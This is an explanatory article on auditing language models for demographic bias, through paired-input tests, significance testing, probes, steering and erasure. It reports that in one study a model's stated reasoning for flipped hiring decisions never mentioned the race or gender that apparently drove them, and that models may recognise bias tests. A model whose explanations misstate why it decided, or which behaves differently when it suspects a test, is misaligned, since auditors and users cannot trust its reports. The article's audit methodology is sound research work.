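# Auditing language models for demographic bias through their internal representations

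## Two ways to look for demographic bias in a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, recruitment platforms use them to screen résumés, and researchers have studied how they would handle credit decisions. A model has demographic bias if it treats people differently because of their gender, race, age or a similar attribute.

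The usual way to look for demographic bias is a paired-input test. An auditor gives the model two inputs that differ only in a demographic cue, which is anything in the text that signals a group, such as a name, a pronoun, a dialect or a college, and compares the outputs. In an internal audit, the auditor studies the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each stage while processing the text. The auditor reads these numbers, or alters them and observes the effect on the output. This requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its computations, so internal audits mostly use models whose developers have published the weights.

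### One mortgage application under two names

Suppose Emily Walsh applies for a mortgage of $300,000. Her file lists an income of $90,000, a credit score in the upper 600s, a loan equal to 80% of the value of the house, and the county she lives in. A lender puts the file into a prompt that asks a language model to act as an underwriter and answer with a single letter, A to approve or B to deny. An auditor then submits the same file but changes the applicant's name to Lakisha Washington.

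In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran this kind of comparison on 1,500 pairs of invented applications, using names that Americans associate with White or Black people. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, whose weights Google has released.

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through this model's 48 layers. Each layer updates the list at every token, using the lists at the tokens before it, so the name, the credit score and the income can all affect the list at the last token of the prompt. After the final layer, the model uses that last list to score every token it could write next. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A and B, then took the higher-scoring letter as the decision.

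The model approved nearly the same share of applications with White-associated names (27.27%) as with Black-associated names (27.13%), but its activations at the last token differed. When Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference in activations between the two versions of each application, its length grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The activations themselves also grow from layer to layer, and at the two layers where the researchers checked, the difference was roughly 1% of the size of the activations. The size of the difference alone doesn't show whether it affects the decision.

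### An attribute as a direction

Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose that at some layer the application produces the activations (4, 1) under the name Emily Walsh and (2, 3) under the name Lakisha Washington. Changing the name lowers the first number by 2 and raises the second by 2. If the same change shifts the activations for every other application in roughly the same way, then the arrow (−2, 2) is a direction for race in this small model, or more exactly for names that suggest race. The model represents the attribute by a combination of the two numbers, not by either one alone.

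In practice, no two pairs shift by exactly the same amount, so researchers work with averages. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe the standard method, which averages the activations over many inputs from each group and subtracts one average from the other. This always produces a direction, even if the model doesn't represent the attribute as a direction. Researchers call the assumption that it does the linear representation hypothesis, and an internal audit that uses directions depends on it.

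### Probe, steering and erasure

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many texts with known labels, stores the activations from one layer and fits the classifier to them, leaving the model itself unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used to fit it. In the small example, a probe could subtract the first number from the second. That gives −3 for Emily Walsh and 1 for Lakisha Washington, and a cut-off at −1 separates the two. The researcher has to choose the attribute beforehand, so a probe for race will not detect an unsuspected religious bias. Belinkov includes this limitation in his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

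Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. The auditor picks a layer, multiplies the direction by a number that sets the strength, adds the result to that layer's activations, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. Adding (−2, 2) to Emily Walsh's (4, 1) gives (2, 3), the activations for Lakisha Washington, although the name in the prompt is still Emily Walsh. Subtracting the direction moves an application's activations the other way. A large multiplier can push the activations further than any change of name would, so a steering result is hard to interpret without knowing the strength used.

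Erasure removes or neutralises the part of the activations that carries an attribute. An auditor might move both versions of the application to their midpoint, (3, 2), or set the part along the race direction to zero, which takes both to (2.5, 2.5). Either way, the probe described above then returns the same value for both names. The two numbers still add up to 5, because erasure along one direction doesn't change anything at right angles to it. The auditor then runs the remaining layers and compares the new decisions with the old ones.

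### Encoded, used, unequal

An auditor can use these tools to ask three separate questions. The first is whether the model encodes the attribute, so that a probe can read it from the activations. The second is whether the decision depends on the attribute, so that changing it inside the model changes the decision. The third is whether outcomes differ between groups. The decision gap measures this as the difference in the rate of favourable decisions between two groups whose inputs are otherwise identical. The inputs must otherwise match because differences in income can also lead to different approval rates among real applicants.

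The small example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the rest of the model is a simple rule that turns the two activations, x and y, into a score and approves any application whose score is above a cut-off.

| Rule for the score | Cut-off | Emily Walsh (4, 1) | Lakisha Washington (2, 3) | Encoded? | Score depends on it? | Decisions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 | 5, approve | 5, approve | yes | no | no |
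| 2x + y | 6 | 9, approve | 7, approve | yes | yes | no |
| 2x + y | 8 | 9, approve | 7, deny | yes | yes | yes |

The activations are the same in every row, so a probe would be equally accurate in all of them. Under the rule x + y, changing the name does not affect the score, because the first number falls by as much as the second rises. Under 2x + y, changing the name lowers the score by two points. With a cut-off of 6, the applicant still gets the loan and a paired-input test on this one application finds nothing, but an applicant with a slightly weaker file could lose the loan. With a cut-off of 8, the same test detects the dependence on the name.

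Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, give the general condition for gender and credit risk. If one direction in the activations mainly determines the predicted risk, the prediction does not depend on gender when the gender direction is approximately at right angles to it. Two directions are at right angles when multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives zero. For the rule x + y and the race direction (−2, 2), the sum is 1 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = 0. For 2x + y, it is 2 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −2, the two points that the applicant lost. In a real model, many layers lie between the activations and the decision, and they may not act like one fixed rule, so auditors steer the model and measure the effect instead of only comparing angles.

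Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, also found evidence that a model can encode information it has no use for. They trained small language-processing networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large set of mixed tenses. Guessing would have given 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started with random vectors instead, accuracy for that type of network fell to about 61%. The experiment tested tense rather than race, and its networks were far smaller than a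 current chatbot, so the results can't be used to estimate how often encoded attributes go unused. They do show that a successful probe doesn't prove the model uses the information.

The mortgage study illustrates a different mistake, inferring from equal outcomes that a model's decisions don't depend on demographic group. Approval rates were nearly identical, but changing the name changed the decision in 22 pairs. In 12 of them the model approved only the applicant with the White-associated name, and in 10 only the applicant with the Black-associated name, so the reversals almost cancelled out. They may have little to do with race, since an application close to the cut-off could flip on any change of wording, including a swap between two names from the same group. Still, the average gap can be near zero even when changing the name changes many individual decisions.

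### The person chatting and the person judged

So far the demographic cue has belonged to a third person, the applicant, while the user was a lender with no stated attributes. The user's attributes can matter too. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, distinguishes "first-person fairness" toward a chatbot's user from "third-person" fairness toward people whom a system ranks, for instance in loan approval, sentencing or résumé screening. The researchers suspect that people use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen those of others.

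The user and the person being written about can both appear in one conversation. Eloundou and colleagues imagine a user called Lakisha who asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter for Emily. Bias in how the model treats Lakisha might show in the quality of the help she gets, and bias in how it treats Emily might show in how warmly the letter recommends her. An auditor who finds a race direction in the activations for this conversation has to establish whose race it tracks, and can't assume that a probe trained on one role will work for the other.

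The two situations also differ in what counts as an outcome. A loan application ends in a decision, so an auditor can count approvals. A chat ends in free text, which may vary between runs even when the prompt and the user's name stay the same, so the auditor has to compare many answers per name and decide which differences matter. Some differences are harmless or even welcome, such as greeting the user by name. Eloundou and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a harmful one, in which a chatbot answers the same question by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

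The cues also differ. An applicant's attributes come from the file, while a user's may come from a name the chatbot has stored, a passing remark, or the way the user writes. The inferred user profile is the set of user attributes that a probe can read from the model's activations during a conversation. It does not include the attributes of an applicant whom the user asks the model to judge.

### Where the two methods come from

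The paired-input test descends from field experiments on discrimination. Researchers in the United Kingdom were already sending out matched job applications around 1970. In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They assigned the names at random, including those of the two applicants above, Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. They estimated that eight extra years of experience made about as large a difference.

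This result is persuasive because the names were assigned at random, so on average the two groups of résumés differed only in the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that a name only suggests race and that an employer may not notice. Tests on language models share this weakness. A language model is easier to test than an employer in one respect, because an auditor can submit an identical file twice without arousing suspicion.

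Internal audits grew out of separate work on word embeddings, an earlier technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence it appears in. In a good embedding, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gave a similar result. Their main embedding came from Google News articles and used 300 numbers per word. They calculated the differences within ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and extracted the one direction that these differences had most in common.

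Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations along the line from "she" to "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" fell at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end. The positions correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. The researchers then subtracted the gender component from words that should be neutral, an early form of erasure.

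In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) replied that such methods mostly hide the bias. They could still recover gender from the distances between supposedly neutral words after the subtraction. The objection also applies to activations, where removing one direction may leave other traces of the attribute.

Probes came into wide use in the same years. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, places the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers mostly tested whether they could recover grammatical properties or sentence length from a layer's activations. Researchers later applied these tools to race and gender in hiring or lending decisions. Karvonen and Marks combine the two approaches. They compare a model's interview decisions on résumés that differ in demographic cues, then neutralise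 the race and gender directions in its activations and compare the decisions again.

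## Running a paired-input test and finding its blind spots

To run a paired-input test, an auditor chooses a decision, a demographic cue and a set of cases, then submits every case to the model with each version of the cue. The statistics are simple. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs, because a biased model can pass a test that uses the wrong prompt, cases or cue.

### Choosing the decision, the cue and the cases

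The auditor should test the decision the model will make in practice, and must choose what to count. Yes-or-no answers are the easiest to count. With free text, counting the wrong thing can hide a difference. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, for career advice, using prompts that stated the user's age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused any request, so counting refusals would have shown no bias. But GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", when the user was a younger man.

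Auditors traditionally use a name to signal an applicant's race or gender. One name per group is too few, because a name may also suggest a social class or generation, and the auditor couldn't separate that effect from the effect of race or gender. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend several names per group for this reason.

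Every case should appear under every version of the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, report breaking this rule by accident in a side experiment on the wording of a hiring prompt. Their schedule gave weaker applications to the candidates with Black-associated names. With one new wording, those candidates' ratings averaged 3.01 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for candidates with White-associated names, which looked like a large racial penalty. The gap disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications across the two groups of names.

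The auditor also needs to know how often the model changes its decision when the prompt stays the same, which can happen because a chatbot usually picks each word partly at random. Young and Matthews gave both versions of a case the same sampling seed, the number that fixes the random choices, and separately measured how often each model changed its decision on an identical prompt. They cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues on a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7% of such repeats. If changing the patient's race flipped 5% of that agent's decisions, the flips alone would not be evidence of bias.

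### From flips to a significance test

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 loan applications, each under a White-associated and a Black-associated name. The counts below are invented.

| | Black-associated name: approve | Black-associated name: deny |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated name: approve | 260 | 40 |
| White-associated name: deny | 15 | 685 |

The model approved 300 applications (30.0%) under the White-associated names and 275 (27.5%) under the Black-associated ones, so the decision gap is 2.5 percentage points. The 945 applications that got the same decision under both names don't affect the gap. Of the 55 flips, the model approved 40 only under the White-associated name and 15 only under the Black-associated one, which gives (40 − 15) / 1,000 = 0.025.

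McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no data, also uses only the flips. If the names made no difference on average, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and 55 flips would split roughly 28 to 27. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

z = (40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) = 25 / 7.42 = 3.37

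Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 7 times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0007), so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.1 to 3.9 points.

An auditor who ignored the pairing would miss this. For the same two approval rates, the usual test for independent samples gives z of about 1.2 and p of about 0.22, because it treats the differences between strong and weak applications as noise. Pairing removes those differences by comparing two versions of the same application.

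When there are few flips, the version of McNemar's test matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions across 9,595 hypothetical scenarios with up to 100 pairs. For small samples, textbooks traditionally advise an exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. With a target of 5% false alarms, that version's actual rate never reached 4%, which makes it more likely to miss real differences. The researchers prefer the mid-p version, which takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. In one of their medical examples, seven patients changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact version gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p version gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result is below the conventional 0.05 threshold. In the loan example, the choice makes no practical difference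 (0.0010 for the exact version and 0.0007 for mid-p).

McNemar's test detects bias only when decisions flip more often in one direction than the other overall. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, 12 decisions flipped one way and 10 the other, which gives z = 0.43 and p ≈ 0.67. Random flips could produce those counts, but so could a model that favours White applicants in one kind of file and Black applicants in another. An auditor who suspects this has to test each kind of file separately, but running more tests produces more false alarms. At the 5% threshold, 36 comparisons on an unbiased model would yield about two "significant" gaps by chance, so auditors use a stricter threshold when they make many comparisons.

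The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. For each type of decision, Vohra and Ravikiran submitted 12 files under 40 names each, giving 480 inputs. One unusual file affects 40 of those inputs, so they aren't 480 separate pieces of evidence. The researchers used regressions that account for this repetition.

### What a null result rules out

A test that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. In their first experiment, Young and Matthews gave four models six invented cases of acute pain, varying the patient's race and sex. No difference was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids, which are too large for a hospital to find the result reassuring. The results for ratings of pain severity were more informative, as a second experiment with 17 models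 and 50 further cases written by clinicians ruled out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method's sensitivity by planting disparities of known size in a set of medical triage rankings and trying to recover them. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. At 0.10 and below, their estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This check takes little work and gives a reader some idea of how large a bias the audit could have missed.

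### Prompts without realistic context

A large and careful test can still give the wrong answer if its prompts are too simple. Karvonen and Marks tested this with real résumés from information technology. They started with 120, dropped nine very long ones, and used names and pronouns to present each candidate as Black or White and as male or female. They then had three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four models with published weights (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B) decide whether to interview each candidate.

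The prompts included an instruction against bias, and the researchers averaged their results over four versions of it. One reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the last set out principles of equal opportunity at length.

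These instructions seemed to work with a bare hiring prompt. All four models with published weights had gaps below about 2 points, and the commercial models were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small and reached 6 to 9 points for the commercial models. The largest gap in any condition was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

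The researchers deleted passages about diversity from Meta's page that might have explained why the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, but gaps of similar size remained in the commercial models. The description of another company, Palantir, also produced gaps in that direction, and the experiments don't identify the cause.

Karvonen and Marks also made the job highly selective by adding to the prompt that the company had received more than 200 applications, could interview ten people, and wanted only candidates in roughly the top 10% of the profession. When the commercial models had to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, the gap under Meta's description disappeared, but it came back when the prompt included the top-10% rule. For that condition, they had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

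Acceptance rates may explain part of the pattern. With the bare prompt, the four models with published weights accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so few résumés can have been close to the cut-off, where a name could change the decision. With realistic context, they accepted between 40% and 83%. Karvonen and Marks did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the consistent direction of the gaps. It does suggest distrusting a null result when the model accepts nearly every candidate.

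The bias did not show in the models' stated reasoning. For the conditions with significant gaps, Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but neither method found race or gender mentioned as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers, under a looser rule that allowed 20 interviews. It interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often, and its decision flipped for 63 résumés. None of the reasoning for those 63 referred to the candidate's race or gender.

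One of the flips shows how the model's justifications can mislead a reviewer, because each sounds reasonable on its own and the inconsistency appears only when the two are compared. The résumé described about 20 years of military IT work and an engineering degree. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, citing her experience and leadership despite the lack of private-sector experience and the dated format. Under the name Todd Baker, it listed much the same strengths and weaknesses but rejected him, citing the format and the military background.

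These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) offers some support for the role of context. It reports that the wording of a job advertisement can trigger bias, with assertive or cooperative vocabulary affecting gender bias and culturally coded language affecting racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no significant demographic gaps in hiring, lending or triage. This doesn't show that the problem has gone away, because their prompts were minimal and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts.

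### Cases with an obvious answer

Clear-cut cases can hide a bias even when the prompt is realistic. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked them to assign each call a priority level from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). In some of the 15 pairs of calls, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name, or described a suspect as a Black man, and the other omitted the detail. The remaining pairs changed a person's gender. Each model classified every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin.

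Six of the 15 scenarios produced almost no difference, with an average absolute shift of 0.015 of a level. They described stabbings, assaults, fights or hostage-takings in progress. The other nine included an abandoned bag, a man loitering near a monument and a caller who had been followed home, and their average absolute shift was 0.207. Those nine account for about 95% of the measured bias and all 34 shifts of half a level or more.

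Guey and colleagues present the two groups by their results and then describe what the scenarios in each have in common, so the p-value they report for the difference deserves little weight. The explanation is still plausible, because the prompt defined the level for violence in progress and left the model no room for judgement. Similarly, in the earlier numerical example, the name could affect the score without changing the decision. That model would pass an audit made up of obvious approvals and denials.

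Averages can conceal the shifts in the ambiguous cases too. In English, the Muslim cue raised the priority of the abandoned bag by 0.385 of a level and lowered that of the man near the monument by 0.233, so the average of the two is below 0.1. In the monument scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.67 levels. The average shift also varied by language. For gender it was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, and for race it was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. Guey and colleagues measured differences between versions and did not assess whether either priority was correct.

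An auditor can find ambiguous cases by experiment. With a loan application, for example, the auditor could lower the income step by step until the model changes its decision, then test different names at that income. If the provider returns the probability of each answer, the auditor can compare the probabilities and detect a shift too small to change the decision.

### Cues that disagree about the same group

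A name, a dialect and an explicit statement can all signal that someone is Black, and auditors often use just one of them to represent the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters. The paper's earlier title was *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, here how a model responds to a person's race or gender.

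The experiment tested how models respond to users from different groups, rather than how they treat third parties. The researchers chose questions whose right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone was breaking the law. They signalled the user's identity in four ways: a stored first name, an explicit note such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, or, for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. They submitted 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

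Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue to a user's race changed a model's answers across the prompts, then correlated the changes. Two different cues for the same racial group had an average correlation of about 0.66, while the same type of cue for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled.

The choice of cue can reverse an audit's conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of question. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues led to statistically distinct results about which racial group did better, and the count was the same for gender. They used as a reference the direction that most cues supported in each combination. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted that direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't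 necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement between cues, not error. Results from names rarely departed from the majority, while those from dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race.

The researchers offer two reasons for the disagreement. One is that cues differ in strength. When asked to infer the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99% of Black users from an explicit note. From a name, Llama identified 5% to 11% of them, depending on the list of names, and GPT-5.2 identified 9% to 36%. A null result with names could mean that the model treats the groups alike, or only that it rarely connected the name with a race.

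Cues also carry other information. A translation into African American Vernacular English changes the grammar and vocabulary of the question, and an earlier conversation adds length and new topics. Reading difficulty significantly predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest gaps of the three models between dialect and standard English. It may have responded to the style of the text without inferring race. Tonneau and colleagues caution that a model's answer about a user's race is not direct evidence of what it represents internally.

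A file about a third party can reveal demographics through details that nobody intended as cues. Karvonen and Marks removed the explicit cues from their résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. When the prompt included Meta's description, models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A college also signals prestige and academic focus, so the comparison doesn't isolate race. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of résumés for professional jobs in Australia, reports that a candidate's ethnic and cultural background can still be recovered after identifying details are removed. The paper adds that this alone doesn't show an effect on hiring.

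### Tests that look like tests

A model that detects a bias test might answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. This was one possible explanation for Lukk's results on charitable aid. The models Lukk tested favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. The disparities grew several times larger when Lukk disguised the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models.

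For the ranking task, the researchers showed models four applications at a time and allowed ties. In the transparent version, the applications were identical except for names associated with different races. In the disguised version, the applications also differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality. The models tied the applications in every transparent set and in none of the disguised sets.

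The models also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not enough to show that the models recognised the test and concealed a preference. A tie is a sensible answer when the applications are otherwise identical and the instructions allow ties. Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell whether recognition or identical content caused the ties, because the two always occurred together. A transparent ranking therefore gives no estimate of bias, whatever the reason for the ties.

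Recognition is hard to measure. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias". In the other, it answered in its own words, and a keyword rule classified the answers.

| Applications shown together | Picked "bias test" from a list | Described a bias test unprompted |
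|---|---|---|
| Identical except for race | 100% | 89% |
| Varied quality, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied quality, same race and gender | 74% | 5% |

The last row is the control. Those sets contained no demographic comparison, but the models still picked "bias test" for 74% of them when it was on the list. Seeing the option evidently led them to choose it. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the two methods as upper and lower limits. Both methods rely on what a model writes about a request afterwards, which may differ from what it computed at the time. When the models saw a single application, as in an ordinary paired-input test, none of the unprompted answers described a bias test.

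The reversal from the charity study did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. However, candidates whose applications were listed first gained 0.11 of a rank position, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049. The confidence interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more than demographics. An auditor who always lists the same group first could still mistake a position effect for bias, or miss a real bias that the position effect cancels out.

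### What better inputs can repair

Position effects are the easiest fault to deal with. An auditor can rotate every group through every position, or test one applicant at a time. The second method also makes the audit harder to recognise, judging by the unprompted answers. If the real system ranks candidates side by side, the auditor still has to test the ranking, using applications of varied quality.

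An auditor can fix unrealistic prompts and clear-cut cases without access to the weights, though it takes more work. The auditor can copy the full prompt from the system in use, including any company description or selection rule, and add cases close to the cut-off. The result then holds only for that configuration. Young and Matthews found that the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Karvonen and Marks used four anti-bias instructions, three companies and two answer formats, with or without a selectivity rule, and combining all of these would make 48 different prompts. An auditor can cover the prompts a recruiter plans to use, but not everything that users of a general chatbot might write.

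Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that occur in real life and reporting the result for each one separately, which protects against a verdict that depends on a single list of names. But this doesn't explain why a cue changes the answers. If a model gives worse advice to users who write in a dialect, it may not be clear from the outputs alone whether the model inferred their race or responded to their writing style. Asking the model is unreliable, because its statements about race, like the reasons it gives for rejecting a résumé, may not describe what produced the decision. A probe provides separate evidence because it doesn't rely on the model's own account.

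## Training probes to read what a chat model infers about its user

To read the profile a chat model infers of its user, a researcher trains a probe on conversations labelled with the user's attributes. Fitting the probe is routine, but published accuracy ranges from near-perfect to little better than guessing, mainly because researchers have used very different conversations.

### Collecting labelled conversations

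The simplest way to get labeled messages is to write them from templates in which the user states an attribute, such as "Hello, I'm a woman." Every label is certain, but real users seldom introduce themselves this way. A language model playing a user with a chosen attribute produces more varied text. Researchers can also record real people talking to a chatbot and ask them about themselves. This comes closest to ordinary use, but it costs more and yields few examples of small groups.

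In a 2024 study that later work builds on, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal representations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an early chat model from Meta with published weights. They used conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played the users. The age groups ran from children to older adults, the gender labels were male and female, and socioeconomic status could be low, middle or high.

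Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that in Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations, the user's attributes show mostly through stereotypes from the model that generated the text. If that model makes its female users talk about clothing design, a probe can succeed by detecting such topics, and the researcher can't tell how well it would work for women who talk about something else.

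### Choosing the token and the layer

A probe reads the activations at one point in the text. Researchers usually choose the last token, because its activations can contain information from all the text before it.

Chen and colleagues took activations from two positions. For their "reading" probes, they added a prompt about the user after the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at the end of that prompt. For their "control" probes, which they also used for steering, they took the activations at the end of the user's message. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on interpreting probe accuracies, reports that the reading probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. The control probes were right 91% to 96% of the time.

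The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the added prompt may cause the model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made. An auditor who wants to know what the model has inferred by the time it starts its reply should read the activations at the end of the user's message.

To choose a layer, researchers usually train a separate probe on each one and compare the scores. The best layer differs between models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found it at layer 20 of 40 in Magistral 24B and layer 33 of 40 in Qwen3 14B. Picking the highest of 40 scores favours layers that scored well by chance, so researchers should choose the layer on one set of conversations and report its score on another.

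### Fitting the classifier

Most of these probes use logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the activations contain only two numbers, x and y, and the probe estimates the probability that the user is a woman. With weights of −1 and 1 and a constant of 1, the score is s = −x + y + 1. A message that produces the activations (4, 1) gets a score of −2 and a probability of 0.12. A message that produces (2, 3) gets a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make the correct labels in the training data as probable as possible. For an attribute with more than two groups, the probe learns a set of weights for each group and picks the group with the highest score.

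Real activations have far more numbers, which makes it easy to fit a probe too closely to its training data. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token, while Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández had 442 training messages for socioeconomic status. A linear classifier with so many more weights than examples can nearly always reproduce the training labels perfectly, even randomly shuffled ones. Researchers limit the problem by penalising large weights, and they ignore the score on the training data.

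### Testing on held-out conversations

The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher divides the conversations into five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. If one person's conversations appear in both the training and test parts, the probe may rely on that person's favourite subjects and appear to have learned something about age or gender. This can happen with PRISM, a collection of real conversations used in several of these studies, because it contains 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people, or about five each. Templates cause the same problem, because the training parts may contain the same greeting as the test part with a different identity in it.

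The probe's accuracy also needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to PRISM, counts 757 men, 718 women and 21 non-binary people among the original participants who gave their gender. Always answering "male" would be right for 51% of them. For ethnicity, always answering "White" would be right for 65%, so a probe with 65% accuracy would do no better than that guess.

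Researchers therefore often report the macro F1 score. For each group, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that group that are correct, and recall is the share of the group's members that the probe identifies correctly. The group's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the groups' F1 scores. For the PRISM participants, a probe that always answers "male" has an F1 of 0.67 for men and zero for the other two groups, so its macro F1 is 0.22.

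A probe can also have a low macro F1 because it fails on a single small group. A probe that classified every man and woman in PRISM correctly but labelled the 21 non-binary participants as men would score about 0.66. Researchers can avoid this by also training a probe on two groups of equal size, where random guessing scores about 0.5.

Another common measure is AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUC does not depend on the cut-off used to assign labels. If a probe gave every White user a 10% probability of being Black and every Black user 20%, its AUC would be 1, although a 50% cut-off would label everyone as White.

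### From stated identities to names and occupations

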